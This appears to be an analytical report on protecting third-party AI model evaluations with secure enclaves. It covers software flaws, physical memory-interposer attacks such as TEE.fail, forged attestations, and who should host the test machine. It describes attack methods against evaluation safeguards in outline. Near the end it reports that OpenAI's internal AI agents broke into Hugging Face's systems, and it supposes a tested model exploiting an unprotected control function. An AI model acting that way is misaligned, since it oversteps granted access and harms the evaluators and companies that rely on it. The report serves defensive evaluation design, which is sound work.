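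A shared review of the software would not have found NEAR AI's missing password, because the company chose that setting itself. Evaluators therefore need software that has very few options and refuses to start if any of them is set unsafely. The developer's and evaluator's key servers can enforce safe settings by withholding the keys to the model weights and test questions from any enclave whose measurements include a debug mode or an unapproved settings file. Someone has to write that rule correctly, but it is short enough for a small organisation to have it checked.

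AI models can do some of the code review, which would make frequent reviews more affordable, but they also help attackers. Miller describes the November incidents as part of a wave of AI-assisted exploits and research on inference companies. Attackers may therefore soon find flaws that have gone unnoticed for years because nobody looked closely at the code.

An evaluator also has more leverage than teemoon had. In OpenMined's procedure, nothing runs until both sides approve. An evaluator that noticed a missing password could refuse to start, and the developer would have to add one or give up the test. The evaluator loses this leverage if it accepts code it hasn't read, as AVERI did with some of Google's.

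### An enclave with two users and no network

Model evaluations avoid much of the danger that NEAR AI faced. A public service has to accept requests from anyone who signs up, and an attacker can probe it for months. An evaluation has two known users and may last an hour. Once both have uploaded their files and checked the attestation, the enclave can close its network connection and open a single channel at the end for the results. An outsider on the internet could not then send it a malicious request.

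The main danger then comes from the people who are already involved:

| Weakness | Who could exploit it in private inference | Who could exploit it in an offline evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Server in bypass mode | Anyone who breaks into the company's network | The host |
| Control function without a password | An outsider whose request gets past the proxy | The evaluator's code, or the tested model |
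| Answer key outside the encryption | The reseller, or anyone who breaks into its servers | The host, if the results travel in the same way |

If the software that runs the model had a function with no password, like SGLang's, a dishonest evaluator could use it to run code next to the developer's weights. The evaluator's program has to talk to that software, and in the Gemini test it did so through a channel inside the machine that would have stayed open even if the network had been cut. A model that was good at hacking might also find the function during a test of its skills.

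The developer can deal with most of this by removing such functions from the evaluation software. A company that serves customers all day may want to load new weights without restarting, but this is unnecessary in a test. A strict limit on the output provides further protection.

NEAR AI and Phala mostly serve open models, so their attackers had little reason to take weights and went after customers' data instead. The incidents are therefore fairly direct evidence about the risk to an evaluator's questions, but much weaker evidence about the risk to a developer's weights, because a thief would try harder to steal an unreleased model.

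These advantages apply only while the model is being tested. Enclaves that serve the tested model to the public have to stay online for months and accept requests from strangers, as NEAR AI's did. An attacker who gained control of the serving software might be able to swap the weights while customers still received a valid attestation for the tested model.

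## Physical attacks and the question of who holds the machine

The intruders at Phala and NEAR AI went around the enclave's hardware protection. In autumn 2025, two university teams showed that somebody with physical access to a server can defeat the protection itself with equipment costing less than $1,000. An outsider would have to get into a guarded building to open the machine, but its owner can open it easily, and in the Gemini test the owner was the developer.

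### Three attacks on encrypted memory

The Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks each use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Everything the processor stores in that module passes through the board, though in encrypted form.

| Attack | Type of memory | Enclaves it defeated | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
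| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

(SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.)

A team at KU Leuven developed Battering RAM, an attack that requires only limited access to a server's motherboard. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack device behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used WireTap, which only observes memory traffic, to extract the key an Intel machine uses to sign attestations.

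Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, so a cautious evaluator could have insisted on a newer machine. In late October the Georgia Tech and Purdue team (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) removed that option with *TEE.fail*, an attack on current Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory. They believe the results affect nearly every server enclave on the market. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but the team built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

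TEE.fail exploits the way servers encrypt memory. As long as the encryption key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose an address holds either "yes" or "no", and the encrypted values are 9c41 and 03be. Someone who learns that 9c41 means "yes" can read every later answer at that address without the key. TEE.fail recovered much longer secrets from repetitions of this kind.

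Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider that physically inspected an enclave's memory could not recover the data, because the keys stay in dedicated hardware. TEE.fail had already shown that this is not enough to protect the data. The Gemini test ran on Intel TDX, one of the technologies that TEE.fail defeated, though nothing suggests that anyone at Google attacked the machine.

Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers resisted such attacks because they encrypted data differently on every write. Intel gave this up in its server chips when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The old limit was far too small for a large language model, so the change that made these evaluations practical also exposed them to physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that it can't repair current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes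 that a fix requires changes to the processor's encryption engine, so the servers now in use will stay vulnerable until they are replaced.

### What a stolen signing key can do

An Intel server proves that it is genuine with a certification key that Intel vouches for. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's system listed as "UpToDate", meaning fully patched. They could then sign reports about enclaves that did not exist.

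A forged report passes all three checks a verifier is supposed to make. The signature leads back to Intel's certificate because the key is genuine. The report contains the verifier's nonce because the forger copies it in. The measurements match because the forger fills in the expected values, which anyone can work out if the software is open source. The forger also supplies the public key for the encrypted connection, so the evaluator's questions or the developer's weights arrive on an ordinary computer where the forger can read them.

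A host with a stolen key can produce a valid signature for a false report without Intel's knowledge. This undermines the argument that a host would need the chip maker's collusion to cheat, since the signature is what the chip maker would have supplied.

The GPU's own attestation doesn't prevent the fraud. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer, while their own GPU ran the work without protection. They did this with applications built on dstack, the software that Phala and NEAR AI use.

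A forger doesn't even have to touch the machine that the parties chose for the test, because a key from any other machine the verifier accepts will do. If a verifier accepts N machines, and each has an independent probability q that somebody has stolen its key, the chance that at least one key is in the wrong hands is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is 0.1 per cent, an illustrative figure, the chance is 63 per cent for 1,000 machines and 0.8 per cent for eight. The risk is greater for a verifier that accepts every genuine Intel server, because a forger can buy one and extract its key at home. Chuang and colleagues therefore describe a whitelist, which lets users accept only specific processors that they know are in secure places. This blocks forgers who use their own servers, but a dishonest host can still extract the key from a listed machine.

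Protecting the signing key would not be enough either. The team also obtained the master key of Secret, a blockchain system that keeps this key inside SGX enclaves, without attacking the attestation system. In a model evaluation, the equivalent would be the key that decrypts the weights.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that a TEE.fail attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. This is an obstacle for a cleaner or a burglar, but a host already administers the operating system and so has everything the attack requires.

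### The manufacturers' reply

The manufacturers don't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, confirms that the research extends to 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also lists physical attacks among the threats its protection does not cover.

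This position is defensible for ordinary cloud customers, who can rely on the cloud company to secure the building. Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator. An evaluation on the developer's own machine is one of these, because the evaluator needs protection from the developer, who has physical access to the machine.

Physical security may not be enough. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD's chips derive a different signing key for each firmware version, which is meant to stop a machine with old firmware from passing as an updated one. Trask and colleagues rely on this property when they say a verifier can reject outdated versions. Someone who has the root secret can derive the key for any version,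 so the check no longer works on Milan chips. Milan is an older generation, and the attack doesn't automatically carry over to newer ones, but an evaluator or developer should refuse Milan machines no matter who guards them.

Since TEE.fail, some operators have tried to add evidence about where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to assure users that their virtual machine is running in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* adds an organisation's endorsement of the machine to the chip maker's. Both approaches help a user who trusts the cloud company. In the Gemini test, AVERI already knew that the machine was in a Google data centre, so they would only have confirmed this.

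### Four places to put the machine

Pour Demain's *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* offers three deployment topologies that distribute trust differently, so that as many developers as possible will agree to take part. The table compares four possible hosts, assuming that the host can carry out a physical attack.

| Who holds the machine | Who could read the other side's secrets | Who could forge an attestation or a score | Who could stop a test under way |
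|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer could read the questions and answers | The developer | The developer |
| Evaluator | The evaluator could read the weights and inference code | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| Independent cloud | The cloud's staff could read both sides' secrets | The cloud's staff | The cloud |
| Jointly supervised site | Nobody, unless they get past the other side's guards | Nobody, on the same condition | Either side |

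If the developer holds the machine, its weights are as safe as they were before, but the evaluator's questions are at risk. A developer with a stolen key could show the evaluator a forged report, receive the questions on an unprotected server, run a more cautious model than the one it sells, and sign a false score. The remedies for the weaknesses of the Gemini pilot (a rebuildable operating system, an independent verifier and a sandbox for Google's code) would not prevent this, because the evaluator would be checking the measurements of an enclave that doesn't exist.

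If the evaluator holds the machine, the risk shifts to the developer's weights. An attacker with $1,000 of equipment could then expose a model that cost tens of millions to train. This could happen even if the evaluator is honest. The developer would be relying on the evaluator's physical security, and a small non-profit probably can't guard a server room against a foreign intelligence service.

Hosting the model may also give an evaluator more access than its test needs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts access into levels. The framework draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It places full access to the computing infrastructure at the white-box level, alongside access to the weights. An evaluator that only wants to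 ask the model 500 questions needs black-box access, but if it owns the server, it also has physical control of the hardware.

Hurel and colleagues identify seven categories of risk in outside evaluation, including model theft, compromised login credentials, and access that continues after the work ends. They match these with technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign responsibility for each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles behind the controls, which include limiting access to what the task requires and to a set period, favour keeping the machine away from the evaluator. But most of the seven categories concern harm to the developer or misuse of its model, so a developer could guard against all of them and still be able to read the test questions.

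### Keeping control of weights on someone else's hardware

OPAQUE, a company that sells enclave software, has proposed a way for developers to let their weights run on machines that others own. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the proposal, an open specification called the Weight Custody Manifest that OPAQUE released in September as a developer preview. OPAQUE wrote it for companies that want to run a purchased model on their own servers, but a developer would face the same problem if an evaluator hosted a test.

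The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains that the model's builder and a custodian both sign these conditions, which include the measurements of approved software. The custodian runs the key broker, the service that releases the key.

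For an evaluation, the developer would send the encrypted weights to the evaluator, and the broker would release the key after the usual attestation check. This check also looks for revoked certificates and covers the GPU if the manifest requires it. The enclave would then have to renew its permission at set intervals. If a renewal failed, the enclave would have to stop running the model and wipe the key.

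Renewal goes beyond ordinary key release because it lets the developer remotely end a test running on the evaluator's machine. The developer can refuse a renewal if it dislikes the early results, so an evaluator should ask for permission that lasts as long as the test.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. But the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The 91 checks in the public test suite also use synthetic certificates, and they don't verify GPU signatures. The demonstration and tests show that the program applies its rules correctly, but they are no evidence that the weights would be safe on a real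 machine.

The manifest can't stop an evaluator who has stolen a signing key. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the chip or an attacker produced it. The broker would approve the forged report and send the key it holds to an unprotected computer. Renewal wouldn't help then, because the instruction to wipe that key goes to software the thief isn't running. OPAQUE refers readers to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

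The manifest would still protect the developer against an honest evaluator's mistakes, such as starting the wrong software or leaving encrypted files on a disk after the test. It also stops an intruder who has only remote access and no signing key, as long as the approved software has no vulnerability like the one in NEAR AI's.

### The case for a neutral host

If neither side can safely let the other hold the machine, a third party could hold it. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, recommends this for a related problem, in which a company wants to prove that secret software has passed a security check. In theory, the check could run in an enclave anywhere, but because of TEE.fail, Imamura argues that the host should be a neutral party with no reason to forge a certificate or steal the software. He suggests cloud companies, since they tightly control access to their data centres and often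 don't disclose where these are.

Microsoft in 2024 and Tinfoil in the GLM-5.1 trial were hosts of this kind, but neither trial put a secret model at risk.

The best argument for a neutral host is that it has little motive to cheat. A cloud company would gain little from a benchmark's questions, and it would lose customers in every industry if they learned that its staff had tapped an enclave. An attack would also be harder for a technician at the company than for a developer or evaluator that owned the machine, because the technician would have to find the right server among thousands, take it out of service and open it without a colleague noticing.

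An enclave is useful even when both parties trust a cloud company, because it is easier to trust the company not to open the server's case than to trust all its staff not to look at the files. If the company's staff ran the test without an enclave, every administrator who can log in to the machine could read the files, and so could an intruder who stole an administrator's password. With an enclave, the parties have to trust only the few people who can physically reach the server and the companies that made the chips and the software.

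A neutral host also has drawbacks, because both sides' secrets would depend on a third party's physical security. When the developer hosts the test, only the evaluator's questions are exposed, and when the evaluator hosts it, only the weights are. Each additional neutral host would add another place from which secrets could leak, as does each additional platform when the same audit is run on several. The weights would also leave the developer's premises, which many developers have so far refused to allow.

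Few companies that own enough GPUs are neutral. Google develops Gemini, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A developer may not want its weights in a competitor's data centre, and an evaluator may distrust a host that profits if the model does well. Smaller hosts such as Tinfoil have fewer ties of this kind, but they also have less money for guards and more to gain from keeping a large AI company as a customer. A government could compel any of these hosts to hand over data.

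A neutral host seems good enough for most test questions, which would be worth little to the host. The reward for bribing a technician could be enormous if the machine holds the weights of an unreleased frontier model, so the developer would reasonably want its own people watching it.

### A site that both sides watch

The developer and evaluator could also guard the machine together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which deals with agreements between countries, proposes a "mutually trusted data center" for evaluations. Neither the model nor the tests could leak from it, and the developer could not fake the results. It would combine better chips, limits on outgoing data, and staff with little outside contact. The report estimates that this would take one to six years. It considers mutual confidence in existing chips difficult to achieve, and suggests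 having inspectors watch the evaluation in person as a simpler fallback.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, proposes a design that relies even less on trustworthy chips. Confidential data never leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form. Guards control access, and inspectors check that the right devices are installed and correctly wired, without having to examine the silicon. Seals and signing keys may add protection, but they are never the only safeguard. A stolen attestation key would do much less harm than in an ordinary enclave test, because the inspectors can see which machine is being used.

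Both proposals are designed for rival states, and building such a site for a single test of 500 questions would be far too expensive. A modest version could be one server in a cage with a lock for each side and cameras that both can watch. An interposer is a physical object between a memory module and its slot, so an inspector who opens the case and knows what to look for has a good chance of finding it.

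The machine's history matters as much as its present condition. A developer could extract the signing key from one of its servers in March, remove the interposer, and present a clean machine to the inspectors in June. The inspectors would find nothing, but the developer could still use the key to forge reports on another computer. The two sides would do better to buy several new servers through an ordinary dealer, pick one at random and keep it under joint guard from then on. The inspectors should also connect their equipment directly to that server so that nobody can redirect their questions to a different machine.

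Constant guarding takes more people than most evaluators have. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one guard on duty at all times requires more than four full-time staff. Cameras and seals reduce the number, and several evaluators could share a permanent site. OpenMined and Pour Demain planned to present a proposal for a European pilot at an event in Brussels on 16 November, with European Commission officials on the panel (event programme, OpenMined, *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies*, 2026). According to the same programme, Tlaie, who did Pour Demain's research, has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September. If OpenMined also supplied the software, another organisation should probably run the site.

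### Evaluators on the developer's premises

Embedded assessments already put evaluators where the developer's machines are. Charnock and colleagues count stronger physical security among the main benefits of these assessments, because evaluators can work with sensitive systems without anything leaving the building. The developer can supervise the evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, restrict what they take home, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor.

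These measures protect the developer. To protect the questions too, the evaluator could bring them encrypted and run them in an enclave on a server that its own staff had inspected. The embedded team would then act as the evaluator's guards at a site where the developer already has many guards. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as one option. These would be particularly useful here because a developer could remove an interposer before a scheduled visit.

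Evaluators working on a developer's premises may still lack access to the machine they need to examine. In July and August 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

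The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since publicly committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want such teams to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with only narrow rights for the developer to redact them. The right to open a server and inspect its memory slots would be a small addition to those terms, but the evaluators would need someone with hardware expertise.
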